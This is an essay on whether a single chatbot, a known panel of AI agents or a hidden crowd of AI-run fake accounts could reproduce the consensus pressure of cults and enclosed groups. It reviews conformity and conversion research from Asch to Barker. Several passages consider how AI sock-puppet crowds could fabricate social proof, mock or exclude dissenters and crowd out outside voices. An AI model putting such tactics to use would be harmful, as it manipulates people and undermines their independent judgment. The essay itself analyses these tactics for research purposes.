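# Whether one AI voice or a simulated crowd can supply group consensus pressure

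## Group consensus pressure and its three possible AI substitutes

Group consensus pressure is the push to agree that a person feels when several others visibly hold the same view, beyond the force of any arguments they give. For example, a recruit at a residential workshop run by a religious or political group eats, walks and sits through lectures with thirty people who all believe the same thing. When the recruit voices a doubt at dinner, the others look puzzled and a little sorry. A person at home who types the same doubt to a chatbot may get a better case for the belief than any lecturer at the workshop could give. But the chatbot is only one voice and has no face, and the person can close the laptop and phone a sister.

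Software might supply the same consensus pressure as the thirty people in three ways: through one assistant, through a panel of agents that everyone knows to be artificial, or through a crowd of fake accounts that pass for human beings. Psychologists have known since Solomon Asch's line-judging experiments of the 1950s that the pressure to conform depends heavily on unanimity, meaning that every other visible member of the group gives the same answer. It is much less clear whether unanimity still matters when the members are machines. Machines can also change minds by arguing well, which is different from group pressure, though the two can look identical from the outside.

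### Two reasons to go along

In their 1955 paper *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard named the two main reasons people agree with a group. Normative influence is influence to conform with another's positive expectations, meaning expectations that bring warmth when a person meets them and estrangement when the person does not. A recruit responds to it when he nods along to keep the group friendly. Informational influence is influence to accept what another says as evidence about reality, as when a recruit reasons that thirty sensible people are unlikely to all be wrong. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone, as when people say things they don't believe to please their friends, or accept an opponent's word as good evidence without wanting to please him.

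The experiment behind these definitions used 101 students and Asch's task, in which a person matches a line with one of three others after hearing everyone else give a plainly wrong answer. Some students sat face to face with three accomplices and made an average of 7.08 errors in the accomplices' direction over 24 rigged trials, split between two series of judgments. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button and saw the other answers as lights on a panel. They averaged 5.92 errors. A further set of students had the same partitions and lights but were also told that they were a group competing with other groups for theatre tickets, and that every member's mistakes would count against the group. They averaged 12.47 errors. The lights provided no better evidence than before, but the students now had an obligation to each other. Seven of the fifteen mentioned feeling obligated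 without being prompted, while nobody in the ungrouped condition did.

A hidden accomplice controlled the lights from a master switch, while students thought they were seeing the judgments of three fellow students. In that sense, the 1955 experiment was already a test of a simulated crowd, and it worked well enough on people who believed the crowd was real.

Deutsch and Gerard also considered the influence of an undisguised machine. Suppose a measuring instrument that has always proved infallible gives a different length for a line than one's own eyes do. They wrote that the reading would certainly carry weight, but that one could hardly call its influence normative, except in a very indirect sense. Their instrument only reports a length, while a chatbot converses, flatters and sympathises, so the remark doesn't settle the matter for present systems. Still, it is sensible to start by assuming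 that a machine people trust has informational influence, and to expect evidence from anyone who claims it has normative influence too.

### Saying it and believing it

How deeply people agree is a separate question from why they agree. Compliance means going along with the group in public while privately keeping one's own view. Private acceptance means adopting the group's view as one's own, so that it persists when nobody is watching.

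Outward conformity and private attitude change can even move in opposite directions. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006), a retrospective on half a century of work, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman describes his doctoral experiment with seventh-grade pupils. The pupils heard a talk about comic books that went against their own opinions, and then wrote essays. Kelman pressed some of them to support the speaker and promised them an attractive reward for it. These pupils conformed most in their essays, but those he left freer to choose changed their attitudes more, as measured by a separate questionnaire.

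Kelman soon found two categories too few. He had been reading about religious and political converts of the "true believer" sort, and about "thought reform", the coercive re-education of prisoners in Communist China. These people were not just mouthing the words. Their beliefs had changed, and yet the new beliefs sat apart from the rest of their values and leaned heavily on outside support. So in *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958) Kelman put a third process between the other two. The fullest definitions come from Kelman (1961), in *Processes of Opinion Change*:

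- **Compliance** is agreement for the sake of a favourable reaction. People should express it only where the other party can observe them.
- **Identification** is agreement that maintains a relationship which forms part of a person's picture of himself, such as membership of a movement. The person does believe it, in public and in private, but only while acting within that relationship.
- **Internalization** is agreement because the content fits the person's own values. It gradually becomes independent of whoever supplied it, and is the closest of the three to private acceptance in the full sense.

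Identification matters here because it describes a familiar kind of convert, whose belief is sincere among fellow members but fades after a few months away from them. Such a person will honestly answer yes if a researcher asks only, "Do you really believe this?"

To separate compliance from acceptance, researchers compare the answers people give in front of a group with those they give in private. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, did this with the same people in a single sitting. A volunteer and three accomplices rated the shade of a grey square on a screen, using a scale of about a hundred points from white to black. The accomplices answered aloud, correctly on some trials and roughly 15 points off on others. The volunteer then either spoke her own answer or typed it unseen. Relative to trials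 on which the accomplices had answered correctly, volunteers' answers moved towards the accomplices' by 1.53 points when typed and 4.33 points when spoken. The researchers treat the private 1.53 points as acceptance and the additional 2.80 as compliance.

The study had only 21 volunteers, all women, so the figures are rough, and the difference between the two components was not statistically significant. Older experiments, which compared separate sets of people, found a similar pattern. In one cited by Sowden and colleagues, conformity fell from 43 percent of trials in public to 12.5 percent in private, while people who faced no group made errors 1 percent of the time. In another they cite, conformity fell from 58 to 33 percent. Some of the group's influence remained in private in each study, but the amount varied a good deal.

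The subtraction also assumes that nobody wants to fit in once the answer is private. The theatre-ticket groups make that doubtful. Their members also answered by anonymous button, and a sense of obligation still doubled their errors, though Deutsch and Gerard conceded that many of them had not grasped how anonymous they were. It is probably safer to treat the private figure as an upper limit on acceptance at that moment than as a measure of acceptance alone.

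An answer typed a few seconds later is also a poor guide to what someone will think next month. To tell identification from internalization, a researcher needs another private answer, given when nothing brings the source to mind. Kelman collected such answers in his 1958 experiment. Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as having power over rewards and punishments, as attractive to be associated with, as a credible expert, or as none of these. Each student then filled in three questionnaires. The speaker would see the first. He would not see the second, but it kept him in mind. The third was private and did not remind students of him. Kelman reports that agreement with the powerful speaker depended on his seeing the answers. Agreement with the attractive speaker depended on students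 having him in mind, even if he would not see their answers, while agreement with the credible speaker persisted without either condition.

All of these changes came from one recorded voice, with no group in the experiment. Because a single credible speaker could sincerely and lastingly convince people in 1958, a chatbot doing the same to its user is no sign that it has reproduced the pressure of a group.

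### How a consensus stays whole

Real groups rarely agree on everything, and newcomers have friends and relatives who disagree. Groups that want to change people therefore tend to control who talks to whom. Sociologists use the term "encapsulation" for cutting a person's contact with outsiders so that the person hears almost entirely from one group. *Therapeutic Drug Communities as Social Cocoons* (Rudy and Greil, 1981), which draws on published accounts of American residential programmes for drug users, distinguishes physical barriers, social rules about whom a newcomer may spend time with, and ideological preparation for the contacts that still occur.

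At Daytop Village, one of these programmes, newcomers could not receive visits from friends or family and could not send or receive letters or phone calls. They could not keep to themselves, either. The staff discouraged them from talking with other newcomers, in case they strengthened each other's doubts. One account has the programme telling parents to hang up if their son telephoned. The agreement that a Daytop newcomer met was real, in that the older residents meant what they said, but the rules had also removed almost everyone who might have spoken against it. (These were treatment programmes, and some newcomers had come to avoid prison, so nobody should assume that a recruitment workshop holds people as tightly.)

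Online, people infer consensus from limited evidence, such as votes, ratings and comments. Social proof is the usual name for these signs of what others think or do when people use them as a guide to what is right. A sock puppet is a false identity whose operator poses as an independent person. One operator with forty sock puppets can fabricate social proof without persuading anyone first.

### The three candidates

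An enclosed human group combines at least four ingredients: several voices, their apparent independence from one another, the power to disapprove of a person or exclude them, and control over that person's other contacts. The AI candidates appear to differ in how much of each ingredient they have.

A single assistant is one AI system that talks with a user under one identity. Because it has only one voice, it can't supply agreement among independent voices, although it can report that most people or most experts hold a view. It can express disapproval, but it has no group from which to expel anyone. It doesn't control whom the user sees, but a lonely user who talks to little else may still end up in something like an enclosure. Kelman counted belonging among the things that make a source attractive enough for an isolated person to identify with.

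An open AI group consists of several AI agents that talk with a person who knows they are AI. It has several members, as a human group does, but they are less independent. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) observe in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* that each member of a human group is a distinct source of knowledge, whereas anyone can set up many agents on the same data, so the number of agents that agree has no bearing on whether they are right. The agents can agree among themselves and leave the user as the only one who disagrees, but they have no power over the user outside the conversation.

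A hidden AI crowd is a set of AI-run accounts or group members that people may take for human beings. The operator can make the crowd as large as they like, and its members seem independent as long as people don't discover the deception. They can mock, ignore or outvote a person, and can drive the person out of a forum they dominate. They might write most of what someone reads on one site but still have no influence in that person's home or workplace.

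| Ingredient | Single assistant | Open AI group | Hidden AI crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of voices | Does one voice gain force by reporting what many others think? | Do people respond to five agents differently from one? | Does each extra account add force, and up to what number? |
| Apparent independence | Do users treat repeated answers from one system as separate confirmations? | Do different names and faces make agents look like separate sources? | Do readers suspect a common operator, and does suspicion weaken the effect? |
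| Power to disapprove or exclude | Do users mind an assistant's disapproval enough to change what they say? | Can people feel left out by agents they know to be software? | Does rejection by unknown accounts weigh as much as rejection by known people? |
| Control over other contacts | Does heavy use crowd out people who would disagree? | Does the influence last once the person talks to others? | Can accounts dominate enough of what a person reads to hide dissent? |

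### Holding the arguments constant

Researchers cannot usefully answer any of these questions unless they control what the voices say. If five agents shift opinions further than one does, the cause may be the number of reasons given rather than the number of speakers. Five speakers ordinarily give more reasons than one, and a person who hears five good reasons may move further than a person who hears two, whoever gives them. That would be persuasion by argument, and the same reasons on a printed sheet might have worked as well.

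One remedy is to leave arguments out, as in the line and colour experiments, where accomplices give answers without reasons. This allows a clean measurement, but it suits questions of fact better than the moral and political convictions that enclosed groups care about. Song and colleagues kept the arguments and fixed them in advance. Their participants discussed whether self-driving cars belong on the roads and whether violent video games promote violence among young people. In one condition, a single agent made every prepared argument. In the others, three or five agents took turns making the same arguments in the same order. A language model, GPT-4, added only brief acknowledgements and questions in reply to what participants wrote, under tight instructions meant to keep it from introducing new arguments. Any difference between the conditions is therefore hard to attribute to the amount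 of argument.

The other two candidates need different comparisons. For a hidden crowd, researchers can post the same comments under one name or under many, and can vary whether readers believe that people wrote them. A single assistant is harder to test because there is no smaller number of voices to compare it with. The closest comparison is probably the same text on a page with no speaker, which would at least show what the conversation adds to the argument.

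Even a well-controlled difference doesn't show why people changed their answers. They may have taken five matching answers as better evidence than one, or they may have disliked being the only one to disagree. To find out which, the researcher has to ask them again in private, and preferably once more some weeks later.

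## Field studies of groups that enclose their converts

In the early 1960s the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark studied a religious group with about twenty American members from the inside. The group followed a Korean who had proclaimed himself the Lord of the Second Advent, and it expected God to restore the world to the state of Eden by 1967. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) uses pseudonyms, but the group was the Unification Church in its first American years, before the public knew its members as Moonies. Lofland and Stark observed it closely from early 1962 to mid-1963 and less intensively for another year. They also interviewed converts' families and workmates, as well as people who had shown interest but never joined. By mid-1963 they counted 21 converts and had full information on 15.

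They explain conversion by seven conditions that work like a funnel, each leaving fewer candidates than the one before. A convert must:

1. feel acute tension over a long period, such as a bad marriage or a thwarted ambition;
2. tend to see such problems in religious terms, and not in psychiatric or political ones;
3. have found the ordinary churches wanting and become a religious seeker;
4. meet the group at a turning point, such as a failed exam, a lost business or a move to a new town;
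5. have or form a bond of affection with at least one member;
6. have no close ties outside the group, or none that get in the way;
7. spend time with members daily, even hourly, if he is to give his life to the cause and not merely profess the belief.

Many people are unhappy, curious about religion and between jobs, and Lofland and Stark thought the converts' troubles were no worse than those of many people who never join anything. They attributed much of conversion to the company converts kept, and described its final step as coming to accept the opinions of one's friends. Miss Lee, the missionary who brought the doctrine to America, had lived in the messiah's house in Korea and enjoyed his company while she still could not agree with his message intellectually. Lester, a graduate student, kept struggling with the doctrine for weeks after he had turned his life over to Miss Lee.

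Miss Lee was the only believer in town when she arrived in 1959. She won over a housewife called Bertha, and the belief then spread to Bertha's two friends, the husband of one of them, and his workmate. These first converts did not face a unanimous crowd like the one in Asch's laboratory, because the crowd formed only later. One persistent advocate was enough to start it, though existing friendships helped her.

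### Ties inside and outside

All five professed the belief for many months without doing much about it. They gave the group their time and money only after Miss Lee moved into the home of one of the couples, a few dozen yards from the other two women. Members understood the value of living close together, and their first priority was to move sympathisers into the communal houses. They spent eleven months persuading one woman to give up her private apartment. Within two months of moving in, she went from lukewarm belief to total dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary. Minnie Mae, one of the original housewives, recalled that whenever someone's faith wavered, others whose faith was firm were there to support them.

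Ties outside the group worked in the opposite direction. A newly married student grew close to Lester and Miss Lee and tentatively began to profess the doctrine. His wife tried to accept it but could not. He rushed in before a prayer meeting and announced in tears that he was finished with the group, though he still thought the message was probably true. He quit months before he lost the last of his belief, much as others had joined before they fully believed.

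Most converts had nobody like this wife. They had moved recently, lived far from their families, or knew many people but were close to none. Where a close tie did exist, the group's ideas could weaken its influence. One convert, a soldier in Oklahoma, received a letter from his mother calling him a fanatic. He was hurt at first, then decided he now understood the rejection Jesus had suffered. Rudy and Greil would call this ideological encapsulation, because the belief had prepared him so thoroughly for contact with outsiders that his mother's objection strengthened it. Unlike physical walls and rules about company, which keep dissent from reaching a person, this mechanism changes how he interprets the dissent he hears.

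The seven conditions are less well supported than the conversion stories they are based on. Lofland and Stark built the model from the same converts they found to fit it, and they had no count of the people who met every condition but did not convert. Even so, Snow and Phillips (1980), in their critical reassessment *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, called it the most refined and widely cited conversion model in sociology. According to Breschel, in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, Lofland later maintained that he had offered the model as an example of how to describe one movement and had not meant it for wider use.

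A study that followed both people who joined and people who left did support the sixth condition. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter gave psychological tests to people at several points during the church's 21-day workshop sequences. *Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980) reports that 71 percent dropped out after the first two days. Those who continued felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. In the end, 9 percent joined. The most informative people in the study were the 20 percent or so who stayed past the first weekend and then went home. They believed as much as the joiners did and felt just as close to the group, but they had stronger personal ties outside it.

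If a warm, unanimous group were enough to convert people, these late dropouts should have joined too. Galanter's study was observational, so the apparent effect of ties to a spouse or close family may be due to something else, such as a settled job. But he tested people during the workshops, so the finding doesn't depend on what converts recalled years later.

### How few people stay

Many people have assumed that such groups can convert almost anyone. *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims* cites a survey of 1,000 New York residents in which 43 percent agreed that it takes brainwashing to move someone from organised religion to a cult.

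The best-known evidence against this view is the sociologist Eileen Barker's study of the Unification Church in Britain, *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). BRIN, a catalogue of British data on religion, lists her samples from 1978 and 1979 as 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend. In a later review of the field, Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reports that nine in ten workshop guests never joined and that most recruits left within two years. In her view, such figures made mind control an unlikely explanation. A review of the book in The Spectator (1984) reports that, of people who volunteered for a two-day workshop, 10 percent joined for more than a week and 4 percent were full-time members two years later.

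People who had merely dropped in were even less likely to stay. According to a passage quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*, fewer than one in 200 visitors to a centre remained in the movement after two years. The passage's workshop figures don't quite match the others, so this figure is best read as a rough indication.

The rates show that the pressure was not irresistible, but they don't show that it was weak. Hardly anyone becomes a full-time missionary after an ordinary weekend away, so 4 percent could be a large effect. But everyone at the workshops had volunteered. Some were already looking for a religious community and might have found another one, and the percentages alone don't show how many.

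Joining is also a very demanding measure of influence. A guest who nodded along to every lecture from Friday to Sunday, grew fond of the hosts and went back to work on Monday would count as a failure in the joining figures, although the weekend may have produced much compliance and even some short-lived belief. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) reports attending a three-day workshop in northern California under an assumed identity. She had expected brainwashing and did not find it, but she was struck by how the members still influenced her through socialisation techniques that she describes as subtle and powerful. Her impressions are those of one person who knew what to look out for, but they are consistent with a setting that influences many guests and recruits very few.

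To match the Moonies, a simulated crowd would need about one in 25 curious volunteers to still be working for it full time two years later.

### What members do besides agreeing

Members who all hold the same view also do many things for and to the newcomer that have nothing to do with holding a view, most obviously showing affection. The Spectator describes workshop hosts who never left a guest alone and showered each one with compliments. Barker recorded that someone in Liverpool told her she had a beautiful nose, and that in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

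The residential drug programmes that Rudy and Greil describe also offered affection, but only after applicants had endured abuse. At Daytop Village, a group of residents interviewed each applicant, called him a liar and worse for an hour or more, and then had him shout that he needed help until they were satisfied. Once he was admitted, the abuse stopped. Residents walked him round the house, introduced him and applauded. Older members had a duty to seek out newcomers and befriend them.

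Members also watched each other. Anyone who saw another resident fail to clean an ashtray had to report it, and could get into more trouble for keeping quiet than the other resident did for leaving it dirty. For a small lapse, such as leaving a light on or turning up late, a fellow resident delivered a "pull-up", a rebuke spoken loudly enough for bystanders to hear. For a serious one, the offender got a "haircut", in which he sat silently in a director's room while a semicircle of residents took turns shouting at him. Daytop held about fifty of these a week. Residents who did not join in the shouting with enough conviction could expect a haircut themselves. Every resident therefore both enforced the rules and was subject to them, and had a personal stake in keeping the others in line.

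Newcomers started by scrubbing bathrooms, whatever their skills, and earned better jobs, better rooms and more freedom as they behaved and talked in the approved way. Several programmes ran businesses, including a restaurant, a moving company and a florist's, so residents depended for their livelihood and social standing on the people whose opinions they were learning to share.

All this made it hard to leave. An applicant who had gone through the interview had already endured humiliation to get in, and every promotion gave him more to lose. Religious converts face similar obstacles. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, lists a spouse, children and a home life among the investments that make it harder for a convert to leave, along with the friends and relatives the convert has already given up. It adds that most groups nonetheless have a high turnover.

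It is harder to say how any of this turns into belief. Chuck Dederich, who founded Synanon, the programme on which the others modelled themselves, expected acceptance to follow compliance. He told newcomers that he did not ask them to believe anything, but that if they acted as if his assumptions were true, the assumptions would come true. Kelman's experiment with rewarded schoolchildren suggests the opposite, but the children wrote only one essay, while Dederich's residents kept up the act for months. One Daytop resident inferred who he was from how others treated him. He said he noticed the change in himself after about nine months, when senior members began to expect responsibility of him and new arrivals began to look up to him.

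Rudy and Greil worked from published accounts, some by writers with an interest in the programmes, so they could not test that conclusion in private, as Kelman might have. They observe that most residents who finished the treatment stayed on as professional ex-addicts. That would fit either identification or internalization, in Kelman's terms, and staff seldom had to find out which one the treatment had produced.

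Software could imitate in writing the praise, surveillance, rank and public rebuke that members supplied. A shared kitchen, a wage or a marriage would be much harder to imitate. Software would also need a substitute for the stake that each Daytop resident had in everyone else's conduct. The enclosure might come about differently, since some heavy chatbot users withdraw from other people without anyone ordering them to.

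### Who tells the story

Much of what the public has heard about enclosed groups comes from people who left them. Barker points out that researchers who favoured the brainwashing thesis rarely studied current members. They relied on former members, especially those who had gone through "deprogramming", in which relatives or hired agents seized a member and held him until he renounced the faith. Several studies found that people who had left voluntarily gave considerably less damning accounts. A deprogrammed member has just spent days hearing from his captors that the group controlled his mind, so his testimony partly reflects a second round of group pressure.

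Galanter, Rabkin and colleagues (1979), in *The "Moonies"*, surveyed 237 current members, who reported much more distress before conversion than after it. Their distress may have fallen as they reported. But Lofland and Stark had already noticed that converts like to describe how terrible life was before and how wonderful it has become, and a questionnaire filled in by believers can't show whether they are remembering accurately or telling the usual conversion story. McKinnon raises the same problem with Lofland and Stark's own theory, arguing that converts rebuild their life stories around the conversion, so a sociologist who asks about their earlier troubles hears the rebuilt version.

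Membership lists don't depend on anyone's memory, but they record only who joined. Snow and Machalek (1983) object to treating every member as a convert, because members differ in how they take part and how committed they are. Barker's 4 percent may include some people who stayed for companionship and miss some who left but kept the beliefs.

Living with a group while events unfold seems to solve both problems, since the observer can see how members behave and need not trust anyone's memory. But it creates a new problem if the observer pretends to be a believer. The most famous such study is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter followed a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin said that extraterrestrials had warned her of a flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers by flying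 saucer beforehand. Neither the saucer nor the flood came. Early that morning she announced a new message, which said the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. *When Prophecy Fails* reports that committed followers who had other believers around them kept their faith and began to seek converts more energetically. On this account, a few people who support each other can keep believing something after events have disproved it.

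Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, uses newly unsealed notes from Festinger's papers to dispute nearly all of this. The group had been recruiting for months before the prophesied date, through magazine articles, letters to editors and long sessions with local teenagers, and it fell apart soon afterwards. Within about a year Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and she never defends the prophecy in the twenty-four volumes of her later teachings. Kelly also cites studies of other groups, including a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i one, in which failed prophecies did not lead to the burst of recruiting that Festinger predicted.

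The most damaging material in the notes concerns the observers' conduct. Riecken had let the group treat him as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure he criticised Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out, and she despaired. When he came back and announced that his doubts were gone, she brightened and wrote the message that called off the flood. Another observer invented a prophetic dream about a flood and produced fake messages from space. Martin had marvelled at how strangers kept arriving unprompted, and according to the researchers' own notes she took two of them, both observers, as independent confirmation of her beliefs.

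The three psychologists and at least five helpers had unintentionally formed a small crowd of false believers among the real ones. Martin's reaction suggests that such a crowd can support a belief as long as its members seem to have reached it separately. Riecken's influence was different because Martin had given him an exalted rank, so his word carried more weight than an ordinary member's.

Kelly's case is weaker on what people continued to believe privately. He found no record that Charles and Lillian Laughead, Martin's chief followers, ever formally recanted, and they and Martin continued to believe in messages from space. Some members held on to the revised prophecy for several days. Earlier reviewers had also concluded that many religious groups outlive a failed prediction, although Kelly argues that they overlooked groups that had vanished and misread several of their cases. Even so,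 the 1956 book is not good evidence that fellow believers can sustain a refuted belief, because the support lasted only days or weeks and the researchers supplied part of it.

### Attitudes that lasted for decades

The classic evidence for much longer-lasting change comes from Bennington College, a new women's college in Vermont, and involved neither prophecy nor physical confinement. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb began measuring the students' political attitudes in 1935. Most came from wealthy, conservative families. They met a liberal faculty and liberal older students, and many became markedly more liberal over their years at college.

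Newcomb and his colleagues questioned the same women again in the 1960s, a kind of follow-up that almost nobody has done with religious converts. A funding application listed on Grantome describes a plan to telephone about 400 surviving participants for a third round and link their answers to those from the 1930s and 1960s. The follow-ups found that the attitudes formed at college had largely persisted. Women who kept these attitudes had often married men and made friends who shared them.

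Newcomb took this as a sign that a changed attitude survives when a person's later surroundings support it. The pattern fits the student who gave up Miss Lee's group for his wife and then slowly stopped believing. But a woman who left Bennington with firm liberal views would probably look for a husband who shared them, so his agreement could be a result of her conviction rather than the reason it lasted. She had also lived through the Depression and the New Deal, which made many Americans who never attended the college more liberal.

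A more recent study gives reason to doubt that a campus shifts its students' views merely by surrounding them with a prevailing opinion. TheScienceBreaker's *College roommates influence each other's political ideology* reports no broad ideological change among students during their first year, though roommates moved towards each other's political views. However, one year is a short time, and an ordinary college encloses its students less than small, isolated Bennington did in the 1930s.

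## Laboratory experiments on unanimous human groups

Newcomers at a religious workshop encounter affection, rank, chores and shared opinion all together, so field researchers can't tell how much the agreement itself influences them. Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s separated agreement from almost everything else. The students he tested met several people who agreed with each other about the length of a line but offered no friendship, arguments or threats.

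### Asch's procedure

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) described the work for general readers, and *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) reported the main experiment in full. A fellow student told the volunteer that an experiment on visual judgment needed one more person. The volunteer joined six to eight other young men, who left him the second-to-last seat. The experimenter showed the group two white cards, one with a single black line and the other with three numbered lines. One of the three matched the single line, and the other two were plainly longer or shorter. Each man in turn called out the number of a line, and the experimenter wrote it down without comment. The group went through 18 pairs of cards in about twenty minutes.

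The other men were all Asch's accomplices. They answered the first two pairs correctly, but on the third they all matched a three-inch line with one that was three-quarters of an inch too long. In total they gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 pairs, with errors of up to an inch and three-quarters. They answered the other six correctly so that the volunteer would keep trusting them. Asch had told them to speak clearly and firmly, but not to look at the volunteer or act surprised at his answers.

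Another 37 students judged the same lines without hearing anyone else's answers. They made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time, and 35 of them made none. The 123 volunteers who faced a unanimous group answered wrongly on 36.8 percent of the trials in which the group gave a wrong answer.

Individuals varied widely around that average. Twenty-nine of the 123 students, nearly a quarter, never went along with the group, while six went along all twelve times. Slightly more than half gave in three times or fewer. Of the 94 who gave in at all, more than half had done so by the second rigged pair, and only 7 percent first gave in after the sixth. Repetition didn't wear people down, at least within one sitting. When Asch tried 36 rigged pairs on another 19 students, their errors came to 37.6 percent, with no clear rise along the way.

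### What the students said, and what they wrote

Asch interviewed each volunteer right after the experiment, before explaining the trick. Of the 54 he asked, 70 percent admitted that the others had made them doubt their accuracy. Doubt was common even among those who never gave in. One of them said he had felt like Malik or Molotov, two Soviet diplomats known for obstinacy.

Some of the students who gave in concluded that eight people were more likely to be right than one. Others could see the right answer but couldn't bear to stand out, often because they feared that the disagreement had exposed some defect in them. A few insisted to the end that they had only reported what they saw. Both normative and informational influence affected the students, sometimes in the same person.

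The students also underestimated how often they had followed the group. Several who had followed it ten times remembered doing so about twice, and the 58 whom Asch asked undercounted by an average of four. He thought most of them didn't want to admit it. People asked whether a crowd or a chatbot swayed them will probably understate its influence for the same reason.

One variation shows how much of the effect depended on speaking aloud. Asch arranged for 14 students to arrive after the group had apparently begun. The experimenter said he couldn't fit them into the round of spoken answers and asked them to write theirs down. They still heard nearly everyone else answer first, but their error rate was only 12.5 percent, about a third of the spoken rate. This fits Deutsch and Gerard's view that normative influence weakens when nobody can tell whose answer is whose.

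On these numbers, roughly two-thirds of the original effect was compliance. The share could be larger, because 13 of the 14 participants assumed the experimenter would later compare their sheets with the group's answers. But 14 people is a very small sample for estimating that share.

### One opponent and several

Asch also varied the number of accomplices. With one accomplice against them, students gave the wrong answer only 3.6 percent of the time. Two accomplices raised the figure to 13.6 percent and three raised it to 31.8 percent. After that it levelled off, and fifteen accomplices had no more effect than three.

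The result for one opponent is the most direct human benchmark for a single assistant. One person who contradicts what someone can plainly see, and gives no reasons, has very little effect. A chatbot has two advantages over that lone opponent, because it gives reasons and people often consult it about things they can't check themselves. Kelman's credible speaker had much the same advantages.

The psychologist Bibb Latané proposed a general rule for the effect of numbers in 1981, as part of his theory of social impact:

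impact = s × N^t

Here s is the impact of a single source, N is the number of sources, and t is an exponent below 1, so each new voice adds less than the one before. If t is 0.5, N^t is the square root of N, so one voice has an impact of s, three voices have 1.73s, and five voices have 2.24s. The second and third voices together add 0.73s, while the fourth and fifth add about 0.50s.

The table compares this square-root version of the rule with Asch's results. The predictions start from his figure for one opponent and assume that errors rise in proportion to impact.

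| Opponents | Wrong answers in Asch's experiment | Wrong answers under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 31.8% | 6.2% |
| 4 | 35.1% | 7.2% |
| 6 | 35.2% | 8.8% |
| 7 | 37.1% | 9.5% |
| 9 | 35.1% | 10.8% |
| 15 | 31.2% | 13.9% |

The rule fits badly. Errors rose almost ninefold between one opponent and three, which would require an exponent of about 2. With any exponent below 1, three voices would have less than three times the impact of one. Errors also stopped rising beyond three opponents, whereas under the rule fifteen voices should have more than twice the impact of three.

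A defender of Latané could reply that the formula describes pressure, not errors. Someone who can see the right answer may give way only when the pressure passes a certain threshold, which would explain the steep start. And if a quarter of people never give way, errors must eventually level off. This is plausible, but the threshold is an extra assumption, and a theorist who can place it anywhere could make the formula fit a wide range of curves.

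The effect of group size on conformity may not follow the same curve in every setting. In *Group size and conformity* (2005), Rod Bond pooled 125 Asch-type experiments in a meta-analysis. He argued that the effect of group size should depend on why people conform, and therefore on whether they answer publicly or privately and whether they face the group or only learn its answers. Three voices were enough in Asch's classroom, but the number may be different in a comment thread.

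Whether the voices seem independent may also matter. Asch believed that the majority had more influence because each man seemed to have judged the lines for himself, and eight people are very unlikely to make the same mistake separately. But in the interviews, many students said they had suspected that the others were just copying the first speaker, and some of these students gave in anyway. One who gave in ten times said that the more the others conformed, the more he did. Perhaps people who mainly want to avoid standing out don't much care how the group came to agree.

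### One ally

When one other person in the room gave correct answers in a variation of Asch's experiment, students made a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous group. They felt warmly towards this partner and said he inspired confidence, but they denied that he was the reason they had resisted the majority.

Asch then tested whether the ally had to be right. In some groups, the majority chose the line furthest from the correct length, while one dissenter chose a wrong line that was closer. The majority's effect fell by about a third, and most of the remaining errors were the milder one the dissenter had made. In other groups, the majority made the milder error and the dissenter chose the worst line. Errors dropped to 9 percent. Even this dissenter freed the students to say what they saw, presumably because he showed that a person could disagree there without consequences.

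In 1971, the psychologists Vernon Allen and John Levine tested whether an ally's competence affects conformity. Some participants had an ally with normal sight, and others had one who wore thick glasses and had failed an eye test in front of them. Even the ally with poor sight reduced conformity on visual judgments, though less than the sighted ally did. Allen and Levine's earlier experiments had found that on questions of fact, a dissenter who was further from the truth than the majority still helped people resist, as in Asch's experiments, but on matters of opinion people needed someone who shared their own view.

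Enclosed groups deal mostly in opinions and beliefs, so a real sympathiser is the greater threat to them. The staff at Daytop Village seem to have understood this when they discouraged newcomers from talking with each other. The married student who left Miss Lee's group had an ally at home, although a wife has more influence than a second opinion alone. If people respond to dissent among AI advisers as they do to dissent among humans, an operator who wanted to press a view through a panel of AI agents would also have to keep every agent in agreement.

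Whether an ally's help lasts depends partly on how the ally stops helping. In one version of the experiment, the partner answered correctly for six trials, during which 18 of 27 students were completely independent. When he then joined the majority, their errors jumped to about the level of students who had never had an ally, so resisting the group earlier had not made them more independent. When the partner instead left the room for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less sharply, and some of his influence remained.

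Asch also tested groups that began by agreeing with the student and then turned against him one by one. The student almost always stayed independent while anyone still agreed with him, but abruptly began to conform once the last supporter had gone. Someone whose friends join a movement one after another may experience something similar, although he wants to keep his friends' good opinion.

### Seventy years of repetitions

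In their 1996 meta-analysis, *Culture and conformity*, Rod Bond and Peter Smith found an average error rate of 25 percent across 44 strict replications of Asch's line task. Asch's own figure was therefore higher than average, but the effect was not limited to the three colleges where he ran it. Capuano and Chekroun (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, report an average standardised effect of 0.89 in the larger set of 125 studies, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

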